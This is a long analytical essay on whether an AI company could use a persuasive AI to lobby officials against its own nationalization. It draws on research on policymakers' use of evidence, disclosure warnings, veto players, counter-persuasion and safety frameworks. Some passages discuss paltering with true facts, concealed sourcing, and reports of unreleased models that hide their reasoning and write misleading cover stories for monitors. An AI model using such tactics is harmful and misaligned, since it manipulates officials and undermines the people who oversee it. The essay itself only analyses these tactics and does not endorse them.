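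Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the effect across everyone invited was closer to 4 points. That is still impressive for a single talk, especially since most of AI's persuasive effect on the public had disappeared after ten months.

In a second experiment, the same researchers asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their town. Some then learned the result of a real study. On average, they moved their estimates towards the result, and further when the study was larger. They showed little tendency to favour findings that agreed with what they already believed. About a quarter didn't change their estimates at all.

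*The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) reports survey experiments in which 954 Danish politicians compared how satisfied users were with two providers of a service. When the researchers labelled one provider as public and the other as private, politicians tended to misread figures that went against their views on privatization. Politicians who saw more evidence relied even more on their existing attitudes, although the researchers had expected more evidence to overcome this bias.

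The difference probably comes from the questions. Hardly any mayor has an ideological view on reminder letters, which are cheap and bring in more tax. Mayors can also introduce them without anyone else's agreement, and a municipal association they trusted had invited them to hear about the letters. The Danish politicians were judging public against private provision. Parties have fought over that issue for a century, and nationalization is the same kind of issue.

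A company might therefore do better with narrower questions, such as how many months the armed forces would need to move their systems to another model. An official who strongly favours public ownership might still accept an unwelcome answer, because it doesn't threaten her beliefs about ownership. Enough such answers could make a nationalization plan look impractical without changing anyone's mind about the principle.

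Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville studied policymakers at workshops run by international development banks. The policymakers gave more weight to results that were better than expected than to results that were worse, and paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. The Brazilian officials showed no clear preference for good news, so this pattern may depend on the setting. If it holds for officials planning a takeover, good news about the plan would influence them more than the company's warnings. Their neglect of uncertainty could help either side, because a shaky estimate of the takeover's cost might affect them almost as much as a solid one.

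None of these studies shows that officials reason better than the public or are generally harder to persuade. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports that the Danish researchers got largely the same results when they repeated their study with ordinary voters. But a later finding by Christensen and Moynihan points to a difference. Asking politicians to justify their evaluations, a common way to make people think more carefully, made them rely more on their political attitudes and less on the information in front of them. Politicians also resisted such corrections more than the public did. An official working on a takeover has to justify her position constantly, to colleagues, journalists and perhaps a court.

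Officials also think less of people who disagree with them. In an experiment Bergan describes, elected local policymakers read an imaginary email from a constituent about raising the minimum wage. They rated the writer as less informed, less sincere and less representative of the community if the writer disagreed with them. Citing a study made policymakers more likely to think the writer understood the issue, and had a larger effect than claiming to have read a lot about it. An AI can add a relevant study to every letter it helps someone write. This would probably help at first, but citations would probably lose their value as a sign of effort once every letter had one.

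In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, Dahlmann and Petersen expect evidence to affect politicians' attitudes eventually, because few politicians can keep denying something unambiguous and stay credible. But that would be too slow to help a company with six weeks to stop a takeover.

### Telling people what the AI is trying to do

Experiments on disclosure test more directly how people respond when they know the speaker's purpose. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with the same persuasive chatbot in July 2026. They chose issues on which AI had been relatively persuasive before. One group saw no notice. A second saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the label and a card that revealed the chatbot's instructions,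 including which side it would argue for and that it should hide its aim of persuading them.

Participants without a notice moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position. Those who saw only the label moved 13.1 points, so the label made almost no difference. Those who also saw the instructions moved 6.3 points, about half as far. They argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative, and wanted harsher penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot.

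The label failed mainly because participants knew they were talking to an AI without it. At least 98% of participants in every group knew this, and 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. A new European Union rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves to users took effect two days after the experiment ended. On this evidence, such a rule would do little to protect officials who already know they are talking to an AI.

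A much vaguer warning also reduces persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with an AI model, some participants read a few sentences explaining that people can instruct AI models to persuade, and that models may present information selectively. The warnings cut the change in people's attitudes by an estimated 48%. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would take, but this added no detectable protection. The warnings didn't noticeably reduce people's general trust in AI.

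The 48% figure is an average of percentage reductions across topics and conditions that differed widely in how far people moved. When the researchers averaged in points instead, the warnings removed about 2.1 points, only about a quarter of the 8.4 or so that people moved without a warning. But the AI nearly always argued against people's starting views, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle even without persuasion. Part of the 8.4 points may therefore have had nothing to do with the AI, in which case the warnings removed a larger share of its effect.

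DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested whether attacking an AI's neutrality makes it less persuasive. They recruited 2,144 Americans who each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then tried to talk them out of it. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party. This reduced persuasion by 28%. Among participants who saw no message, 34% completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who saw the message and photograph.

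People discounted what ChatGPT said even though it had instructions to stay truthful and was defending the position that most economists hold. The message led them to write more and argue harder, so disengagement apparently doesn't explain why ChatGPT was less persuasive. The researchers found no evidence that the message mattered less to people who thought they knew the topic well.

The exception is *Just the Facts*, where a similar notice made no detectable difference. It studied conspiracy theories, on which an AI can often produce conclusive evidence. Orchinik and Rand studied political disputes with reasonable arguments on both sides, and caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. If so, suspicion would undermine a company's opinions about a takeover more than its factual claims.

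### How far officials resemble people who got a warning

Officials facing a company that is fighting for its independence will know its purpose without a warning card, because their colleagues and supporters of the takeover will remind them. If this knowledge halved the AI's usual effect of about 13 points, roughly 6.5 points would remain, close to the 6.9 points that professional canvassers achieved with people who had received no warning.

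Officials would be just as suspicious of the company's human lobbyists, so the AI might keep its relative advantage. If knowing the motive halved everyone's effect, the AI's lead of 4.6 points over elite debaters would shrink to 2.3. But the experiments with state legislators suggest that officials may discount a known lobbyist almost completely, which would leave the AI with almost no lead. AI's lead was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about an issue, as these officials would.

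Officials might also be less suspicious than the participants who got warnings. Everyone in the British experiment was told that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation, yet those who saw no notice still moved by 12.6 points. Knowing that someone has an interest in the outcome may therefore not protect people much. Persuasion fell among participants who saw a notice, just before the conversation, revealing that the chatbot had orders to hide its purpose. Officials would get no such surprise from a company that openly opposed the takeover. But Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced persuasion without exposing any secret orders, so people may only need a reminder at the right moment.

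Nobody has tested whether such reminders keep working. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the effect of disclosure may weaken as people get used to it. An official hears from interested parties every day, and much of what she knows about the industries she regulates comes from them, so she can't dismiss all of it and still do her job.

The comparison doesn't hold at all when an official doesn't know who is speaking, as when the company's arguments reach her through an apparently neutral adviser or her AI assistant. The legislative staff member's briefings show how valuable such a go-between could be, though the evidence is thin. A general warning about AI has an advantage here because no one has to know whose interests a particular model serves, but it wouldn't guard against a think-tank report signed by a person.

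Hiding the source is also risky. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, people judged openly persuasive outreach less acceptable and more damaging to their trust in the organization than outreach that only offered information. They also judged AI outreach more harshly than outreach by a person. An official who discovered that the company had secretly written the advice she relied on would have much better reason to be angry than they did.

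The company could instead look for people whom officials already trust. Adam Berinsky's experiments on a false rumour, which 50CAN summarizes, show how much the messenger can matter. While the US Congress was debating a major health care law in 2009, a rumour spread that it would create "death panels". Berinsky tested the rumour on 1,597 people in the months after the law passed. Support for the law was 51% in the comparison group and 42% among those who read the rumour. Support was 48% when a Republican politician corrected the rumour, but 37% when a Democrat did. People seem to have found the Republican more credible because his party opposed the law and he was speaking against its interest.

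For an AI company, the equivalent would be a senator who has spent years demanding tighter control of AI but thinks this takeover is a mistake. By Bayes' rule, officials would learn far more from her opposition than from the chief executive's, because she would be unlikely to oppose the plan unless she meant it. But unless she already has doubts about the takeover, the company must first persuade her, and she has the same reason as other officials to discount its arguments, since she knows what it wants.

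Finally, officials can check what they hear. A participant in a survey experiment has a few minutes and usually no help, so distrusting the source is one of the few defences available. A minister who distrusts the company's estimate of compensation can send it to the treasury. If the treasury arrives at the same figure, she no longer has to rely on the company's word, so its motive hardly matters. The most promising way for an AI to influence officials who know it works for the company is therefore to find the facts that count most against the takeover and present them in a form that a sceptical civil servant could confirm in an afternoon.

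However, officials can only check what the company shows them. The paper that left out the theft of the model's weights would pass the treasury's inspection because every figure in it was correct.

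## How many officials would have to be persuaded

Even if that paper turns the minister who reads it against the takeover, she may be unable to stop it. Premise 5 is that enough of the right officials act on what the company tells them, and sceptics doubt it because governments rarely leave a large decision to one person. But unlike a prisoner trying to talk his way out, a threatened company starts out free, and in some takeovers it stays free if just one official refuses to go along. In others, any of several officials can issue the order, so the company has to persuade all of them.

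### Veto players and existing policy

A veto player is a person or body that has to agree before policy can change. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) uses the idea to compare how easily different countries change their policies. Presidents and legislative chambers are veto players because a constitution makes them so, while parties become veto players by joining a coalition that can't govern without them. Change gets harder as the number of veto players rises and as their views move apart. Even with three veto players, a company has no ally among them if the president and both chambers of Congress already want a takeover. A chamber acts by majority, so a company that persuades one legislator is still far from winning over the chamber.

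*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) has the best measurement of how far this protects existing policy in Washington. Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials about 98 randomly chosen issues, and followed each one for about four years. Policy had not changed on almost seven issues in ten after two years, and on six in ten after four. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot.

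A company resisting nationalization would be defending existing policy, which is easier than changing it. Greater resources helped defenders somewhat. Those with a large resource advantage had an estimated 94% chance of keeping the policy for two years, compared with 76% for those at a disadvantage. Across all the issues, though, Baumgartner and colleagues found that resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure, largely because well-funded groups tended to face well-funded opponents.

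The defenders had an estimated 88% chance of keeping a policy for two years when the White House wasn't pushing to change it, and a 29% chance when it was. The lower figure applies to the opening scenario, in which the head of government asked for the takeover plan. But it rests on only twelve issues, and presidents may push for changes they expect to win, so their choice of issues, rather than their power, may explain some of the drop. The sample also came mostly from lobbyists who work on Congress, so it probably includes too few decisions that agencies make on their own, which is how much of soft nationalization would happen.

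Baumgartner and colleagues also found very few neutral decision-makers. About 40% of the advocates they identified were government officials, who had already chosen a side and were lobbying their colleagues. A company fighting a takeover would therefore find few undecided officials to persuade, but it would probably have some allies inside the government who could make its case in meetings that lobbyists don't attend.

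### Who can order what in the United States

Congress could nationalize an AI company by statute. The bill would normally have to pass a committee, the House and the Senate, where ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, and then the president would have to sign it. So 41 senators can usually block it, and a hostile committee chair can delay it for months. The takings clause of the Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes for public use. When the company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, any legislator can respectably cite the price as a reason to vote no. Restricting what a company may do with its own model would cost the government much less, because courts seldom treat a regulation as a taking.

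Without a new statute, a president has narrower powers, and their exact limits are unclear. In September 2026, President Trump said that existing laws, including the Defense Production Act of 1950, already let the government rein in AI. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reports experts' warning that nobody has tested such laws on the most advanced models. The Act lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers, which the government does routinely. It also has much broader language about making companies accept contracts and allocating their goods and services. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

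In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) worked out what that language might cover. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had just threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Both sides would have a reasonable case if he demanded the existing model without the company's contractual limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. But the Act doesn't clearly allow him to demand a product that doesn't exist, such as a model retrained to remove its safeguards. The Supreme Court had recently struck down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs under the major questions doctrine, which makes courts sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from an ambiguous law.

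The Act no longer includes a power to take property. Congress let that part expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Military Selective Service Act still lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces. Its text covers articles and materials from plants and mines, so it would be hard to apply to a language model. The main law on economic emergencies lets a president block transactions that involve a foreign interest, so it would also be hard to use to seize an American company.

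A president might claim that his office gives him the power anyway. Harry Truman tried this in April 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he needed authority from Congress. The Defense Production Act still let the government take property then, but the government had considered the procedure too slow. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, weakest when he acts against its will, and uncertain when Congress has been silent. An AI company could argue that Congress showed its will by letting the power to take property expire. The company would have a good chance of winning, though Truman's government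 held the mills for most of the eight weeks before the ruling.

Orders that stop short of seizure need fewer people. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and immediately afterwards Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk to national security, three days after making his threat. Trump and Hegseth needed no vote in Congress to take these steps. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, called the designation political theatre and predicted that it would not last. But Rozenshtein points out that a threat under the Defense Production Act can work without a court victory if it is credible enough to make a company give in.

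Sometimes a company can't tell whom it has to persuade. The Cairo Review describes how the government restricted access to Fable 5. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials to the problem, and intelligence agencies, White House officials and the companies seem to have improvised a decision together, though nobody had settled who had the authority to make it. A company with a strong case would have had to guess where to send it, and the most influential person might have worked for one of its own suppliers.

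The Defense Production Act does give the company one unusual opening, because inaction by Congress would weaken the government's position. Apart from a few permanent provisions, the Act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains. The latest extension lasts only until 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*. But the Act also serves ordinary military procurement, and Congress put the extension in a stopgap bill that keeps federal agencies running. The bill passed 90 to 6 in the Senate and 370 to 48 in the House, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Act has lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025, and Congress revived it.

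In Britain, a company would have fewer chances to stop a takeover. Tsebelis counts only one veto player in a Westminster system with a single governing party, because the party that controls the legislature also forms the government. In April 2025, Parliament met on a Saturday and passed a law the same day that let ministers direct the British Steel works at Scunthorpe, whose Chinese owner was preparing to close the blast furnaces. Ownership did not change, so this was soft nationalization. A company facing such a government has to persuade the prime minister and perhaps a few senior colleagues. A backbencher persuaded by the company would probably still vote with her party. Coalition governments are easier to block, because each partner can refuse.

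### How the odds depend on the route

Let p be the chance that the company persuades any one decision-maker to refuse, and suppose for now that they all decide independently. A statute might need four approvals, from a committee, the House, the Senate and the president. The company avoids nationalization if at least one refuses, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)⁴. If p is 0.2, the probability is 59%.

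If any of three officials can order the takeover alone, the company has to persuade all three, which has a probability of p³, or 0.8%. With the same persuasive skill, it is more than seventy times as likely to escape under the statute.

A government with both routes open can try the second if the first fails, and the company has only about a 0.5% chance of blocking both. Once an order has taken effect, the company becomes the side asking for change. To reverse the order by statute, it would need all four approvals itself, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Real campaigns for change succeed more often than that, but they still usually fail. Baumgartner and colleagues estimated that sides seeking change had a 24% chance of getting any within two years, and a 6% chance when the administration defended existing policy.

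A court can matter more than all this persuasion. If the order by one of the three officials had an even chance of failing on legal grounds, the company's chance of escape would rise from 0.8% to about 50%, and hardly any of that increase would come from persuading officials. The company has to make its case to a judge in filings and hearings, where the government responds, and can't lobby the judge in private.

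The 0.2 is invented. The closest measurement is from experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which the newest chatbots raised the share of people on their side by 12 to 19 percentage points. If knowing the company's motive halved the 19-point effect on officials, p would be about 0.09, and the company would have a 31% chance against the statute and a 0.07% chance against the three officials.

This simple version also treats a whole chamber as one person. When a group votes, the company's chance depends on how many members it has to turn. If seven members of a nine-person committee favour the takeover, the company must turn three of them to leave a majority against it. If p, its chance of turning each member, is 0.2, it succeeds 15% of the time, and if p is 0.4, it succeeds 58% of the time. Doubling p nearly quadruples the company's chance of winning because it raises the average number of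 members turned from 1.4 to 2.8, close to the three it needs.

The threshold is sharper in a larger body, where lucky and unlucky conversations average out. If 261 of the 435 members of the House favour a takeover bill, the company has to turn 44 of them, or about 17%. It succeeds about 22% of the time when p is 0.15 and about 91% of the time when p is 0.2. So if human lobbyists could turn 15% of the bill's supporters and the AI could turn 20%, the difference would probably save the company. Raising the share from 5% to 10% would make almost no difference, because the company would still lose, but by fewer votes.

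### When officials move together

Officials don't decide independently, especially when one AI model is trying to persuade them all with the same evidence. Suppose the company's main argument is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it is strong, each official has a 0.4 chance of accepting it, and if it is weak, nobody accepts it, so the average chance is still 0.2. If the officials' decisions were perfectly correlated, they would all accept the argument or all reject it.

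| Route | Whom the company must persuade | Officials decide independently | Argument is strong half the time | All move together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute with four approvals | Any one of four | 59% | 44% | 20% |
| Order by any of three officials | All three | 0.8% | 3.2% | 20% |
| Committee of nine, seven in favour | Three of seven | 15% | 29% | 20% |

When officials tend to respond to an argument the same way, the company's chances improve if it needs to persuade all of them and get worse if it needs only one. Against the statute, the company benefits from having several separate chances, unless the same flaw defeats its argument everywhere. Its chance with the committee is highest in the middle column, because a strong argument that persuades two members in five will often persuade three of the seven.

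A company that relied on a single AI model would probably be closer to the last two columns than one with a varied team of lobbyists. A former general and a tax lawyer make different mistakes, whereas an AI might give every official the same doubtful figure. A treasury analyst who found it would warn the other departments. Most officials also have no time to study a takeover and will follow a colleague who has done so.

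Party discipline has a similar effect, but it also changes whom the company should approach. Suppose five of the committee's seven supporters vote as their party leader tells them to. The other two are not enough to defeat the plan, so the company has to win over the leader, who brings all five votes. Its chance of success is then p, which is 20% instead of 15% when p is 0.2, but 40% instead of 58% when p is 0.4. Discipline helps a weak persuader, because persuading one person is enough, but hurts a stronger one, who would probably have won over enough members separately.

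People who expect AI persuasion to become nearly irresistible can accept this argument and still think the company would escape nationalization. If p is 0.95, even the three officials who can each act alone would all refuse 86% of the time. But these calculations assume that an official who agrees with the company will do what it wants.

### What holds officials in place

In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. Robert Bork, the department's third most senior official, dismissed the prosecutor that evening. The refusals didn't stop the order because Nixon could keep going until he found someone willing. Public outcry forced him to accept a new prosecutor, so the refusals weren't pointless.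 But an official whom a president can replace is not really a veto player, and many of the two hundred people in the opening scenario are in that position.

Refusing would also conflict with most of these officials' jobs. A civil servant assigned to write the takeover plan can think the takeover is a mistake and still write a good plan, as civil servants often do for policies they dislike. She may include the company's best arguments in a section on risks. That would help the company somewhat, but the person who asked for the plan would still make the decision.

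Fear of blame also pushes officials towards supporting a takeover. If a security chief argues against it and a foreign service then steals the company's next model, everyone will know that the government followed his advice. Nobody can prove that a takeover was the cause if the company's research slows down afterwards. The security chief could therefore support the takeover to protect himself, even if he agrees with the company that a theft is unlikely.

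A senior official usually has to give reasons for changing her mind, and the staff who read them may be less persuaded by the company's arguments than she was. Some of the evidence may also be secret. In the Fable 5 case, according to The Cairo Review, the government gave no specifics about the flaw it suspected. A company can't rebut an intelligence report it has never seen, however well its AI argues, and an official who has read the report will notice that the company's brief doesn't address it.

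A company that spends a year winning over a deputy minister has to start again when he changes jobs, though the people pushing for the takeover face the same problem. Turnover can also change policy, as it did in a mining dispute that Baumgartner and colleagues followed. In 1997, a lawyer at the US Interior Department issued an opinion that limited how much land mines could use for processing ore. The industry lobbied Congress to overturn it and by the end of 1999 had won only an exemption for one proposed mine. Then George W. Bush became president, and his appointees withdrew the policy. If an AI company could delay a takeover until after an election, it might not need to persuade the current officials.

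### Whether doubt is enough

A company might be able to delay a takeover without getting any official to change sides. If officials who favoured the takeover became less sure of it, they might ask for another review or let a different bill go first, and the plan could run out of time. Doubt may also be easier to produce than agreement. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which 1,968 people talked with GPT-4. The researchers told the model to strengthen people's views on issues such as housing and immigration, weaken those views, or talk about something other than politics. The model made people less confident in their views but showed no sign of making them more confident, and the effects lasted for up to 21 days.

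Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, write more cautiously about what appears to be the same experiment. Among the 1,293 adults who took part in both rounds, confidence fell by about 4 percentage points on average, and they call the effects modest. On that evidence, an official who was 80% sure about the takeover would end up 76% sure. AI may have lowered confidence more than it raised it partly because people who start out very confident have little room to become more so. The experiment used GPT-4, which is far behind current models, and these might have larger effects in both directions.

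Whether 4 points could matter depends on what happens if the official does nothing. A committee chair with twenty bills and time for six may drop the takeover bill because she has become slightly less keen on it. Here the bias towards existing policy that Baumgartner and colleagues found already helps the company, so it needs to persuade her only slightly.

Doubt is much less likely to stop an official who fears what will happen if she waits. Suppose she believes that the theft of a model would do ten times as much damage as a takeover, and that the takeover would prevent the theft. She should then support the takeover whenever she thinks the chance of a theft is above 10%. If the AI lowered her estimate from 60% to 40%, a far larger shift than any in the experiment, she would still sign. To change her decision, the company would have to convince her that the theft was very unlikely, that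 it would do less damage than she thought, or that a milder measure would prevent it. The last is probably the easiest to argue, and it would mean arguing for soft nationalization.

By the end of the Washington study, advocates had been working on most of its 98 issues for at least six years, so a stalled plan could easily outlast the officials' doubts. The weakening effect may also hurt the company, because its allies in government need enough confidence to keep resisting, and the experiment provides no evidence that an AI can give them that confidence.

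A little doubt also would not stop an official who has a deadline. If the head of government asks after six weeks whether the plan is ready, the official will hand it over.

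## Whether the state could answer in kind

People who want the takeover will also be briefing that official while she writes her plan. Most experiments on AI persuasion gave participants one persuader and no opponent, so they provide little evidence about arguments with two sides. Premise 6, that the state cannot answer in kind, fails if the government or anyone else who favours the takeover can make a comparable case to the same officials.

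### When people hear both sides

Political scientists have tested counter-persuasion, which is argument from the other side that reaches the same audience. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) asked Americans whether they would allow a hate group to hold a political rally. 85% said yes when the question opened with the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it opened with the risk of violence. But people who heard both considerations together mostly sided with the one that fitted their existing principles.

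Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) also varied the quality of the arguments. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, adults and students read different mixtures of arguments about limits on urban growth and about a rally by an extremist group. Strong arguments on opposite sides roughly cancelled out, but strong arguments beat weak ones, and repeating a weak argument did little to help it. Weak arguments sometimes backfired, apparently because they made the strong argument on the other side look better.

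In a takeover, both sides would have strong arguments, since compensation is expensive and the theft of a model is dangerous. An official who hears both will probably end up roughly where her own values put her. That helps the company if most officials already disliked the idea and hurts it if they liked it.

The order of the arguments can also matter. In a 2010 study, Chong and Druckman found that competing messages cancelled out when people received them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who thought hard about each message as it arrived tended to keep their first conclusion. An official working on the takeover is more like these people, so the company would gain by reaching her before the government does.

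A government doesn't need to match the company's persuader to stop it. In the earlier House of Representatives example, the company had to persuade 44 of a bill's 261 supporters to switch sides. If a reply from the government lowered each supporter's chance of switching from 20% to 15%, the company's chance of winning would drop from about 91% to about 22%.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two AI models debate questions about a story, each defending a different answer. Human judges who couldn't read the story then had to pick the right one. Judges were right 60% of the time without any help and 88% of the time after reading a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which gives some reason to hope that truth has an advantage in a fair debate.

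However, both debaters had read the story, and a tool confirmed that their quotations were genuine. In a dispute over nationalization, only the company has the information needed to judge which engineers would be hard to replace, or what would break if the army ran the data centres.

### Who would make the government's case

The government could get a persuasive AI from a rival company, and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic suggests it could do so quickly. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks hours after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

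Rivals may not want a takeover, though, because a company that sees the state seize its competitor has reason to fear that it will be next. OpenAI took the Pentagon's business but said publicly that the government should not have designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Such a rival might sell the government a model while its lobbyists argued against nationalization, but the government would still have the model.

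The state could also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, where no AI company could watch the work or cut off access. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Some security officials would refuse to draft a takeover plan with a Chinese model, so for them the relevant gap may be six months.

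Raschka's calculation uses general benchmark scores, which don't measure persuasion, and the gap in persuasion may well be smaller. In the British experiments of 2025, a small downloadable model that researchers had trained to persuade was about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. A government could train a model the same way and test it on its own officials, a more realistic audience than the company could recruit.

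Congress regularly forbids federal agencies to spend money on publicity or propaganda that it hasn't authorized. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken this rule. The agency had written a message supporting its clean water policy and got people to post it on social media, where readers couldn't tell that the agency had written it. So a federal agency that ran a hidden AI campaign for a takeover would probably be breaking the law. But it can brief officials openly, and a president who wants the takeover can argue for it in public.

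### The models a company keeps for itself

All of this assumes the company's persuader is roughly as good as the models available to others. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that it may be much better. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Many employees no longer believe anyone can release these models safely, and some want the companies to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

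Comparing downloadable models with public ones therefore understates the company's possible lead. But the unreleased models' known strengths are in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research, and no one has published a measurement of how well they persuade. If we assume that an unreleased model's lead is equivalent to a thousandfold increase in training compute, the trend from the 2025 experiments again implies an extra effect of less than five points. The government's public model would offset the rest of the private model's effect. A company that trained its private model specifically to persuade might have a larger lead.

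Not every unreleased model is far ahead. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) described a model that Anthropic used heavily for coding and generating data but had no plans to release. Anthropic reported a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than Mythos had brought earlier in the year.

Cotra (2026) explains in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the top AI companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, but that once AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead that short could leave the leader's model vastly more powerful than everyone else's. The police, the armed forces and the public might then have to depend on one company's AI for protection against that same AI. If the government's only adequate adviser on nationalizing the company were the company's own model,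 premise 6 would hold completely.

Cotra's first remedy is to require companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally, with a third party checking compliance. The government could then buy the same model the company uses to argue its case. But the employees in Mills's report think some of those models are too dangerous to release, so the rule might force companies either to sell something unsafe or to stop using it themselves. Giving a few government offices supervised access would address premise 6 at less risk. The voluntary 30-day pathway that the White House set up in June would not provide this access, because it covers only models being prepared for release.

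In a comment on the essay, Linch says partial or full nationalization is much more likely than a company gaining that kind of power, and worries about what the executive branch would do with control of the models.

A company that used its strongest model to persuade ministers would also be taking a risk. Mills's sources describe internal models that hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If the company's staff can't tell what such a model is doing, they can't be sure it is telling ministers what the company wants.

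### False claims and corrections

When a case is false, rebutting it can do more than cancel its effect. Costello and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. The model raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory, and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The participants it had misled then talked to another copy of the model, which corrected the first one's false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started.

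So a correction more than undid the damage, even though the model that made it was no better than the one that had caused the damage. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The correction came immediately, everyone received it, participants learned that the first AI had misled them, and the second AI could address each of the first one's false claims. A government official would have no transcript of what a company's chatbot had told a committee chair's aide. If officials kept copies of their conversations with the company's AI, the government would at least know which claims to answer.

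In a separate experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate information. Its effect when promoting a theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't make the case, often because it started presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue as instructed, it kept 64% of its effect.

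It did this by paltering, Costello and colleagues' term for arranging true statements so that they suggest a false conclusion. The company paper that left out the theft of the weights does the same, so requiring every statement to be true wouldn't prevent it. Someone who already knew about the theft would have to notice the omission.

One result suggests that a false case may not spread far even when it persuades people. The researchers asked people to write a social media post before and after talking to an AI. When the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, the share who would publicly post against it rose by 22 percentage points. When the AI argued for one, the share who would post in support rose by less than 9 points with every model tested, although with most models private beliefs had moved about as far in either direction. Perhaps people are more careful about what they repeat in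 front of others. If officials are also careful in this way, a minister might privately accept a doubtful brief and still not want to defend it in cabinet.

### Restraints on the company

The company's own model might refuse to help. Costello and colleagues told four leading models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do so in 97% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94% and Gemini 3 Pro in 88%, but GPT-5.2 in only 21%. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory instead, and lowered belief in it by 14 points.

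Such a refusal protects the public from users, but it does little to protect them from the company that trained the model, which can train the refusal out. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to assess Anthropic's policy positions as candidly as anyone else's and to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Open lobbying against a takeover is legitimate, so a model that followed these rules would presumably help with it, but might object to a campaign that hid its source. Cotra's second remedy would similarly require companies to train models to obey the law rather than the company, and a third party would check that nobody had secretly trained them otherwise. Most of the opening scenario is legal, so a law-abiding model could still carry out most of it.

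The companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond, treat persuasion quite differently. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, made persuasion one of four tracked risks. The highest of its four risk levels was for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and OpenAI promised not to develop such a model further. In April 2025 it took persuasion off the list. It now relies on its rules for model behaviour, its investigations of misuse, and restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. Those restrictions apply to customers and do not stop OpenAI from lobbying on its own behalf.

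In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models in its 2024 policy, but left them out of its commitments because it thought the ability was too poorly understood.

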